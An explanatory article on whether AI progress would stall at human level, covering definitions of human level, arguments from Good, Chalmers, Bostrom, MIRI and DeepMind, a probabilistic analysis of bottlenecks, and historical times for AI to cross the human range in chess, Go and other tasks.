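# Would AI stay at human level? What would have to block further progress

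## What human level and plateau mean, and what could happen next

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs about as well as a person on most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, programming and research. For most of the field's history, people asked whether anyone could build it, and when. As systems have come closer, people have increasingly asked whether AI that reaches human level would stay near it for years or go past it. Some expect it to stay there, because current systems learn largely from what humans have written, and because money, chips and easy ideas eventually run short. Others think there is nothing special about human level that would stop progress, so it is no more likely to stop there than somewhat below it or far above it.

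People on the two sides often mean different things by "human level", and sometimes by "stop" as well, so the terms need some care.

### Which humans?

"Human level" can mean the level of the median person, a top expert, or a large group of experts working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the lowest of these standards, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, plan for a higher level, "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

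Other definitions are based on occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys for AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A more demanding definition on the list requires AI to equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

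These standards can be far apart, depending on the task. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray or prove a theorem, so the median is hardly a standard for specialist work. But the median adult is very good at everyday planning and following a conversation, and the best adult is not much better. AI can therefore have "reached human level" by the standard of the median adult while still falling short of an expert.

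Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 description of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues require more. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform large groups of experts, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable. Without a date, the human standard would keep rising, and a group with unlimited future technology could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.

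There is a wide gap between what the median person can do and what ten thousand experts could do in a decade. Genewein and colleagues place in that gap a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks, and they grant that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use the Legg-Hutter score as a rough guide. This theoretical measure averages a system's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can measure this score for a real system, but it helps show that "human level" is a region on a long scale that extends well below and above it.

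### Uneven ability

Real systems do not move up such a scale evenly. One system can be above human level on some tasks and below it on others, and researchers often call this uneven ability "jagged". It appears even within a single occupation. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that, by OpenAI's own assessment, the company's AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software to run a finished model.

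Part of the unevenness comes from the difference between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, but they are still weak at learning continually from experience and making sound decisions in interactive settings. Beating humans on a benchmark (a standard test for AI) can overstate how well a system would do the corresponding job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train systems for the test.

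Reaching human level therefore happens over a period rather than on a single date. The Go program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players in 2016. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that OpenAI's o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some tests of programming and science. By the time a general system's weakest skills reach the human median, its strongest will have been superhuman for years, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start.

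In late November 2026 the best systems are well into this period. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI systems do less well at ordinary paid work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25% of 240 real freelance projects (El País of Uruguay, *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried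 six models on the daily tasks of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls the new model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as performing at the level of most experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs as a whole.

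### Effective compute, and what counts as a plateau

Judging whether progress has stopped or only slowed requires a rough idea of its usual speed. A common measure of the inputs is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples with the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware, larger spending and better algorithms, then round down. They call the estimate conservative and stress that the true rate could be well above or below it. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

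How this growth affects ability is much less certain. If each further step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, tenfold growth a year produces one step a year, and ability rises linearly. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider either relationship, or anything in between, possible.

A plateau is a period of years in which the best systems' ability stays inside the human range, which on a given task runs from a weak or novice human to the best human. A quiet half-year between two model releases does not qualify, and neither does a long stall far above every human. A system that climbs from the median human to the top expert over eight years is not on a plateau either, because it is still improving, even though it is inside the human range the whole time.

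Genewein and colleagues make much the same distinction between possible bottlenecks that could cause a plateau "for a number of years (or more)" and "mere frictions" that would slow progress without halting it. They do not claim to know which bottlenecks belong in which group.

Slow progress can easily be mistaken for a plateau. If going from median to top expert on some task takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute (an illustrative number), it would take two years at tenfold annual growth, between six and seven years if compute doubled annually, and more than seventeen years at 30% annual growth. People living through those seventeen years would probably say that AI had got stuck, yet nothing would have blocked it, and it would eventually leave the human range without any new discovery. A true plateau ends only when something removes whatever is holding ability down. Flat results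 over a year or two are therefore weak evidence for a plateau, and the cause of the flatness matters more than the shape of the curve.

### The possible courses

In the most dramatic course, rapid passage, AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. People usually imagine this happening through AI that improves AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes how a machine of roughly human ability could create a more intelligent one, which could then create one more intelligent still. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research would produce more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which would automate still more research, in a runaway loop. Such a loop is usually called an intelligence explosion.

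AI could also pass through the human range gradually, over many years or decades. Human-level systems would speed up research, but each new advance would take more effort than the last, and the speedup and the required effort would grow at roughly the same rate. Genewein and colleagues argue that the long-run outcome depends on the difference between these two growth rates, which is hard to measure early on. Rapid and gradual passage may therefore look alike at the start.

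Progress could also plateau within the human range. The practical effects would depend heavily on where it stopped. Systems stuck at the median could take over a good deal of routine office work, whereas systems stuck at the level of top experts could do much of the world's research. One proposed cause of a plateau is that systems that learn from human concepts cannot form new ones.

Ability might instead level off somewhat above the human range, where AI beats any individual but falls short of DeepMind's ten thousand experts. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least once groups of AI systems are counted, and they lean towards a plateau above human level if there is one at all. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute to decide the final level. All exponential growth ends, and this is a common argument against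 superintelligence, but it doesn't show where the growth will end. Predicting a plateau at human level requires a further reason why the limit should fall inside the human range.

People could also choose to stop AI progress. Governments might limit the ability of new systems after an accident or a public backlash, or companies might agree to hold back. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown as a bottleneck but add that economic and military rivalry may override it. Such a stop could come at any level of ability, including below the human range, and whoever imposed it could lift it.

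Finally, individual systems could stay at the same level of ability while their number and speed keep growing. This can happen whether the plateau is technical or deliberate, as long as the supply of effective compute keeps rising. In that case, Genewein and colleagues think it would become possible within a few years to run millions of human-level systems or more, and that these could organise themselves into something like companies or research institutes. Shah and colleagues think that just automating present human abilities, at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish.

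AI might stall before it reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the present recipe, which trains a large model mostly on human data and then refines it, will not reach AGI without additions. But we can infer little from a stall below human level about what would happen once AI got there, for two reasons. The human brain proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and we have no such proof for anything above it. But only systems near human level can stand in for human researchers across the board, so the strongest reason to expect acceleration hardly applies to an earlier stall.

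### What turns on the answer

The main practical question is how many years people would have with systems near their own level before they had to deal with much more capable ones, if they ever did. Shah and colleagues warn that accelerating progress would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react to them. They add that a system becomes harder to supervise the further its abilities exceed the supervisor's. During a plateau, experts could still follow most of what AI systems did, test safeguards on them, and learn from failures before more capable systems arrived. Courts, schools and employers, which change slowly, could adjust to one kind of system instead of a series of them.

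The Riemann proof is a small example of the alternative. It is about 17 million lines of code, and *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that no human could check it by reading. Mathematicians trust it because a simple, well-understood program can verify each step. Few other fields have such a checker. If AI surpassed the best experts in medicine or economic policy, people would have to judge its advice some other way, and they would need time to find out which methods work.

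How long AI stays at human level also affects how long existing safety plans remain useful. Shah and colleagues design theirs for systems up to about the 99th percentile of skilled adults and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Such a plan could serve for years if ability levelled off there, but might cover only a few months if AI passed through that level rapidly. The plan also assumes that ability will not jump far ahead of gradual increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort, so that developers can test each step before the next. Shah and colleagues note that this assumption does not limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. If the inputs grow very fast, the steps may all be small and still leave almost no time between them.

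## The argument that a lasting plateau needs several barriers at once

The main argument against a long plateau at human level is that it would require an unlikely coincidence. Developers have several ways of raising AI ability, and if each one works without the others, progress stops only when all of them are blocked. For AI to stay at human level, the last method still working must also become blocked while AI is within the human range, and all the methods must stay blocked for years. A full set of obstacles at that point would be surprising, even though a single one would not be very surprising.

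The argument grew out of an older one that had only one route in it.

### From one route to several

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine and so set off what Good called an intelligence explosion.

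This argument starts with a machine already well beyond the human range, so it does not show that human-level AI would ever reach that level. It also relies on a single route, machines that design machines, so one failure would defeat it. For instance, the sequence would soon end if greater intelligence did not make machines better at design.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. He calls the second claim the extension premise. A plateau at human level would prevent the step it describes, from the middle of the human range to just past its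 top.

His case for this premise depends on how people make the first human-level system. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would all qualify, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, or run the learning process for longer. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation, which copies a brain neuron by neuron, doesn't qualify either, because making an accurate copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers answers that emulations would still help people find an extendible method. People could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, alter them, and learn from them how thinking works.

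The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that every method of improvement has a limit. In a later reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers agrees that no single method is likely to lead all the way to superintelligence, but points out that getting past human level takes only a small, finite extension. The size of that extension depends on how wide the human range is.

The argument is a weaker case against plateaus than it looks, because Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, but the extension premise as he officially states it is compatible with AI staying at human level for twenty years.

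Every premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". For Chalmers, a defeater is something that stops people or machines from using their existing ability to create intelligence, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build. If people simply lack the ability to build anything cleverer than themselves, he calls that a structural obstacle, and he has to argue against it. A critic who heard the argument as a talk, writing for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), paraphrased the qualification more broadly as "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading the conclusion would be close to empty.

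Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, but Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. Our ability to create intelligence might run out exactly at human level, but he sees little reason to expect that in advance. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, its successor improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains come to only about 21%, so machines designing machines would carry AI only a little above its starting point. Chalmers thinks larger gains are likelier, because even among humans a modest difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make an enormous difference to what they design. But he calls the issue difficult, and in his reply to the 26 commentaries he regrets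 that none concentrated on it.

Diminishing returns would end Good's sequence but leave other ways for AI to improve. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might well pass human level without pausing there. The philosopher Thorstad counts Bostrom and Chalmers among those who have defended the idea of a singularity at length, and adds that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse it.

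*The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI, gives several separate reasons to expect no ceiling at human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can redesign software far more quickly than people can change their brains. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but developers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many processors. And when programs learned to play Go or predict protein structures, they spent little or no time at the level of top professionals.

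MIRI concludes that all this makes a long plateau at the level of the best human scientists and engineers "much less likely". The essay also states flatly that there is no ceiling, but its reasons better support the milder claim. Fast transistors make a system quick, but they don't by themselves let it solve problems it couldn't before. The limits on evolution suggest that better minds are possible, but they don't show that anyone knows how to build one.

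Shah and colleagues make the same view an explicit assumption of their safety planning. Their "no human ceiling" assumption is that AI will not stop advancing at a task once it matches the most capable human at that task. They support it with three claims:

1. AI already performs far above every human at several tasks. In chess, the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 98.8%. (Programs and people earn their ratings against separate pools of opponents, so the figure is rough.)
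2. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
3. There is no principled argument, as far as they know, why AI should stop improving when it matches the best humans.

The first claim is secure, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. When Shah and colleagues were writing, most superhuman systems were specialists, and general systems still performed within the human range. One of their best examples of a general system, OpenAI's o1, scored at the 89th percentile on a test of competitive programming. The second claim was therefore largely an extrapolation. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier models have since constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. This makes the second claim look stronger, although a machine can check results in mathematics, as it can in chess. The third claim is based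 on a search and needs separate treatment.

### Seven bottlenecks and their counters

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to further progress. Developers could scale up computing power, models and data. They could change the basic design or training method, usually called a paradigm shift. They could combine many human-level systems into groups that are more capable than any member. Or they could rely on recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. These routes "do not block each other", and progress on one may speed up the rest. For example, if scaling stopped producing gains, researchers would probably look harder for new paradigms.

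The same study lists seven bottlenecks that might slow or stop progress beyond human level, and suggests what might counter each.

| Bottleneck | How it could hold ability down | Proposed counter |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | The supply of good training data stops growing fast enough | Synthetic data, simulations, data from systems' own practice; methods that need less data |
| Resources | Money, chips, energy and sites cannot keep pace with scaling | Income from AI in use; greater efficiency; large-scale construction |
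| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks, even with additions, cannot reach AGI | Research that extends or replaces them, perhaps with help from AI below human level |
| Research gets harder | Each advance takes more effort as easy discoveries run out | AI that needs fewer experiments and chooses better hypotheses; cheaper digital researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems that learn from human concepts cannot form new ones | More and faster systems working in groups; learning by direct interaction |
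| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above human level quickly enough to guide training | AI that helps to create tests and assists human graders |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead governments to cap ability | Economic and military rivalry |

Most of these bottlenecks would hinder some routes to further progress more than others. The data wall and the shortage of resources would mainly limit scaling, and Genewein and colleagues think resource limits might matter only marginally if most progress came from better algorithms. The limits of neural networks would end one kind of scaling but would also give researchers a strong reason to seek a new paradigm. The abstraction barrier might cap what each individual system can do but leave groups of systems free to go further. The evaluation problem affects every route, since developers need to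 be able to tell a better system from a worse one.

A deliberate slowdown could block every route at once. Chalmers thought that a lack of will, or active prevention, was the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. He discussed with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent AI at or above human level. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. DeepMind's list includes essentially the same counterargument.

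Most of the other counters depend on AI itself to generate the training data, earn the money for more chips, do the research and help with the grading. If AI stalled at a level where it did all of this badly, these counters would fail together. So it matters a great deal which humans "human level" refers to. The median person is not a researcher, and AI at that level might give little help with any bottleneck on the list, while AI at the level of top experts could work on all of them. Genewein and colleagues accept a version of this point. They consider the rising difficulty of research perhaps only a minor friction, unless progress stops before AI systems become useful researchers or research assistants.

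### The premises and a worked example

The argument from coincidence has four premises:

1. There are several routes to greater ability.
2. Any one of them can carry progress alone, so a plateau needs a barrier on each.
3. The last barrier takes hold while ability is still inside the human range.
4. The barriers hold for years.

The third premise doesn't require every barrier to appear at the same point. A route that closes early stays closed, and ability levels off where the last route closes. Requiring the barriers to coincide would make a plateau look less likely than it is.

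Suppose, for illustration, that there are four routes past human level, and each has a 50% chance of being blocked by a lasting barrier inside the human range. A lasting plateau requires all four to be blocked. If the barriers are independent, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

If the second premise is false and progress needs all four routes, it continues only if all four stay open. With each barrier as likely as before, the probability of that is again 6.25%, so the probability that progress stops is 93.75%.

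Whether the barriers are independent matters almost as much. Suppose some shared cause, such as a global ban, has a 0.2 probability of blocking all four routes at once, and the barriers are otherwise independent as before. The probability that all four routes close is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.0625) = 25%, four times the original figure. A small part of the increase comes from making each route more likely to close (0.6 instead of 0.5). If we lower the independent risks so that each route still closes half the time overall, the probability that all four close is about 22%.

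If a shared cause with a 20% chance of occurring can close every route, the chance that all of them close is at least 20%, no matter how many routes there are. If the routes were independent, having eight instead of four would lower the calculated chance to 0.4%, and dividing them more finely would lower it further. Listing more routes therefore helps the argument only if the new ones can fail separately from the old.

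### Substitutes, complements and shared causes

Economists call inputs substitutes if one can replace another, and complements if they are useful only together. Tea and coffee are substitutes for most people, while a car and its fuel are complements. The argument treats the routes to greater AI ability as substitutes, but the evidence for this is mixed.

The growth of effective compute is one case that supports the argument, because losing one or even two of its three sources would slow it without stopping it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of about 1.5, larger spending about 2.5 and better algorithms about 3. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year. If hardware also stopped improving, better algorithms alone would still triple it each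 year.

There is also direct evidence that some inputs can replace others. Shah and colleagues cite work by Jones (2021) in which developers of game-playing programs could smoothly and predictably trade computation during training for computation during play without changing a program's playing strength.

For language models, size and data behave more like complements. DeepMind's Chinchilla beat larger models that had trained on too little data, which Genewein and colleagues take to suggest that developers may need to scale models, data and computing power together. Research also depends on several inputs at once. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person must still run experiments and wait for the results, and a better chip design is of little use until somebody manufactures the chip.

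The four routes also share inputs. Scaling needs chips, large groups of AI systems need them to run on, automated researchers need them to think and to run experiments, and a new paradigm needs them before anyone can show that it works at scale. In the worked example, an input that every route needs acts like a shared cause, because all the routes fail together if it fails. Money may be another such input. Shah and colleagues, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), report that the pace of algorithmic progress seems closely tied to the level of investment. An investment slump could therefore slow algorithmic progress and hardware spending at the same time, even though the two are separate factors in the calculation of effective compute.

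The four routes are most plausibly partly separate but dependent on a few shared inputs. Treating them as fully independent therefore makes the argument look stronger than it is, but treating them as strict complements is also wrong, because shortages usually raise an input's price before they make it unavailable, and developers then use less of it. If so, the chance of a plateau depends mainly on whether the shared inputs fail, and the number of routes matters much less than it first appears to.

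### Where the stop would fall

Even if progress is certain to stop, AI will stay at human level only if the stop falls within the human range. Suppose progress will stop somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, and is equally likely to stop in each. The chance of a plateau at human level is then 10% if AI crosses the human range in one of those orders of magnitude, and 30% if the crossing takes three.

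These numbers are again only an illustration, and they depend heavily on the scale. A uniform distribution over the raw quantity of effective compute would put nine-tenths of the probability in the last order of magnitude and little in any earlier band. Chalmers makes a related point that the argument for an intelligence explosion, if it works on one measure of intelligence, will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Because the inputs to AI grow by multiplication, counting in orders of magnitude is a reasonable choice here, though not the only possible one.

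Where progress stops also depends on whether the routes can substitute for one another. In a simple example, the human range lies between five and six orders of magnitude from the start of a ten-order scale, and each of the four routes has a barrier that is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. AI in this example has already reached the bottom of the human range.

If the routes are substitutes, progress ends at the furthest barrier, and the chance that that barrier lies inside the human range is about 7%. If they are complements, progress ends at the nearest barrier. Since AI has got this far, all four barriers must lie in the remaining five orders. Each has an 80% chance of lying beyond the human range, so there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four do, and a 59% chance that progress stops inside the human range.

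Human level is not special under either assumption, but a plateau there would be a remarkable coincidence under one and the most likely outcome under the other.

### Is human level an arbitrary point?

The best objection to the whole argument is that the human range is a special part of the scale, not one stretch among many as the calculation assumes. People supply the data current systems learn from, grade much of their work, design them, and choose human performance as the target. If all of these stop supporting further progress at about the same point, several barriers at human level would have a common explanation rather than being a coincidence.

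The training data are the clearest case of a limit tied to human ability. A system that learns to reproduce human work is somewhat like a brain emulation, because a better copy gets closer to the original but does not obviously surpass it. This gives the abstraction barrier, unlike a shortage of chips, a reason to appear near human level. Even so, the data include the best work of leading experts in every field, so a limit that came from the data would probably lie near the top of the human range, well above the median.

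Grading has a similar limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that once a system's answers are better than any person's, developers can no longer compare them with human solutions, or at least not fast enough. Weak grading could hurt every form of training, including the kind that recursive improvement would need.

Human designers and the goal of matching human ability are weaker reasons to expect a lasting plateau. People can build programs that outperform them at particular tasks, such as chess. I. J. Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, and MIRI describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI that can do anything a human can do. This goal affects which tests developers write and which data they buy, but a company that reached it would have strong commercial reasons to keep improving its AI.

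In the worked example, dependence on people could be the shared cause that closes all the routes at once. In the calculation about location, it adds probability at human level. How much it adds depends on how many routes it closes, and some stay at least partly open. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and, as MIRI notes, surpassed every human player within three days. It could do so because the rules of Go determine who has won. Groups of systems might also exceed the ability of their members, even if no member ever formed a new concept.

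A new paradigm could address the abstraction barrier directly by training systems to form concepts from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues warn that such systems would have to test their ideas against reality, and that faster computing does not speed up chemical reactions or biological processes. Progress might then slow to the pace of experimental science, in which case AI would pass through the human range slowly rather than plateau there.

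Human level is also special in a way that favours continued progress, because AI can then begin to take over work that people have been doing, including design and some of the grading. A replacement for human help therefore becomes available at roughly the stage when that help becomes inadequate. The objection shows that human level is not an arbitrary point, but it does not show that progress is more likely to stop there. That depends on whether AI can replace human data and judgement as well as human labour. The answer may differ between fields, because few have anything like a proof checker.

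### What a failed search for a ceiling proves

Shah and colleagues claim that no principled argument supports a human ceiling. Their main evidence, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they looked for such an argument and did not find one. They add that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike human ones, and that ability has so far risen with computing power.

A failed search for a principled reason why AI would stop at human level is some evidence against such a ceiling, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the search was to succeed if a ceiling existed. Suppose, again for illustration, that the initial probability of a ceiling is 20%, and that careful researchers would have a 50% chance of identifying the reason for it if it existed and would find nothing if it didn't. Their failure lowers the probability to about 11%. If they had only a 10% chance of recognising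 the reason in advance, the probability falls only to about 18%. The second case may be closer to the truth, since nobody has a good theory of why particular training methods produce particular abilities.

The result of the search has also become less clear. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which shares three authors with the earlier DeepMind study, seriously considers the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, formulated the hypothesis. He argues that computation cannot, even in principle, discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality. Many researchers would reject that premise, but at least one argument of the kind that Shah and colleagues had looked for now exists.

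The claim is also narrower than it seems, because AI could plateau without a principled ceiling, meaning a reason why it could never exceed the best humans. A plateau needs only barriers that last for some years, and these can be entirely practical. For example, a long electricity shortage or a treaty between governments could keep AI at one level for a decade.

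## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

The wider the human range is, the more likely it is that a barrier to progress falls inside it. Even if nothing blocked progress, a wide range would give people more time with near-human systems, because AI would need years to cross it. According to one well-known argument, the range is so narrow that AI will pass through it almost at once.

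### The narrow-range argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the argument in *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein, because they deal only with human minds. He places the two at almost the same point on a longer line that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs". When Yudkowsky showed a diagram of this longer line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged much further along.

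Bostrom applies the idea to the pace of AI in a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He imagines AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. In his scenario, AI surpasses Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist, "a few moments later".

One argument for a quick crossing is that human brains are very similar, so the dullest and the most brilliant people differ little in design, and engineers should need little time to get from one to the other. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that the brains are similar but denies that this is evidence about engineering time. She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which reach hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl.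 A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to mend because the rest of a fast car is already there. Somebody whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour has no such design to work from, and may be two centuries of work away from a fast one. Likewise, Einstein may be a better-made copy of the same design as the village idiot.

Harmful mutations would produce such differences in any population. New mutations appear in each generation, natural selection removes them, and the balance between the two determines how much people vary. People would vary like this whether the brain was easy or hard to improve by design, so engineers can learn very little from the variation about how hard it is to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead humans long ago and did not then quickly surpass living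 ones.

One of Grace's readers replied that computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace answered that the best existing AI is by definition the best design anyone has, and that it would be odd to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Her answer is weaker now than it was in 2015, because developers regularly get more capable systems by training larger versions of much the same design. But the larger versions need more computing power, which costs far more than a simple repair.

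Grace's reply removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. That question has to be answered with evidence about performance, which varies widely among people. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, the research group Grace writes for, cites a 1957 study by Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. It also cites a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts is unsure how much of this variation comes from general ability and how much from learning.

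### Measured crossing times

AI Impacts has also estimated how long AI took to cross the human range on particular tasks.

| Task | Lower marker | Upper marker | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating of 800, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
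| StarCraft (a video game) | Person who has just learned the game, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below a specialist, 1996 | Level with specialists or slightly better, 2016 | 20 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 |

These markers vary in quality. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses as its end point a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional player. That player seems to have ranked 13th that season, so the best human was still some way above that level. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

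In draughts, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never won a match against him, but the University of Alberta, where its developers worked, says it was clear by 1996 that the program was much stronger than any human. The date when AI reached the lower end of the human range is less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers it partly from a television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program. That program won a famous game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he first won that title four years later. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that people later exaggerated the achievement.

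The three-year figure for photographs depends partly on weak benchmarks of human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) bases the lower end of the human range on five people, whose median accuracy was 81% with five guesses per picture. It bases the upper end on a single practised annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. Hardly anyone trains seriously at this task, so a human champion might do better, which would make the crossing time longer. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* also reports that humans outperform such models in real-world use, despite the models' high scores on standard image collections.

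AI can take a long time to close even a small gap with human experts, as it did in detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy ones, while specialists averaged 82% and 95%. It was already better than specialists at catching disease, but researchers didn't match them on both measures until 2016. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, but the dates given there are twenty years apart.

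For many other tasks, nobody can calculate how long AI took to cross the human range because researchers tested the programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out. The data for the quiz show Jeopardy cover only part of the range. AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best one, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range, starting from beginner level, would have taken at least a decade.

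### Chess before and after the best human

Chess has the longest record of AI performance both below and above the best human level. Players are rated on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how well each will score against the other. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with the Bernstein program of 1957, probably the first complete chess program, at a rating of about 800. That figure comes from a book that cites no source. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list begins in 1984, when the best program was rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

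In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts does not count this as the point when programs surpassed the best humans, because a weaker player can win a single match. It chooses 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later set the human record of 2882. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

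By these figures, programs gained about 31 points a year between 1957 and 1984, 58 between 1984 and 2006, and 47 between 2006 and 2020. Progress slowed a little after programs passed the best human but was still faster than before 1984, and the record shows no sign of a barrier at human level.

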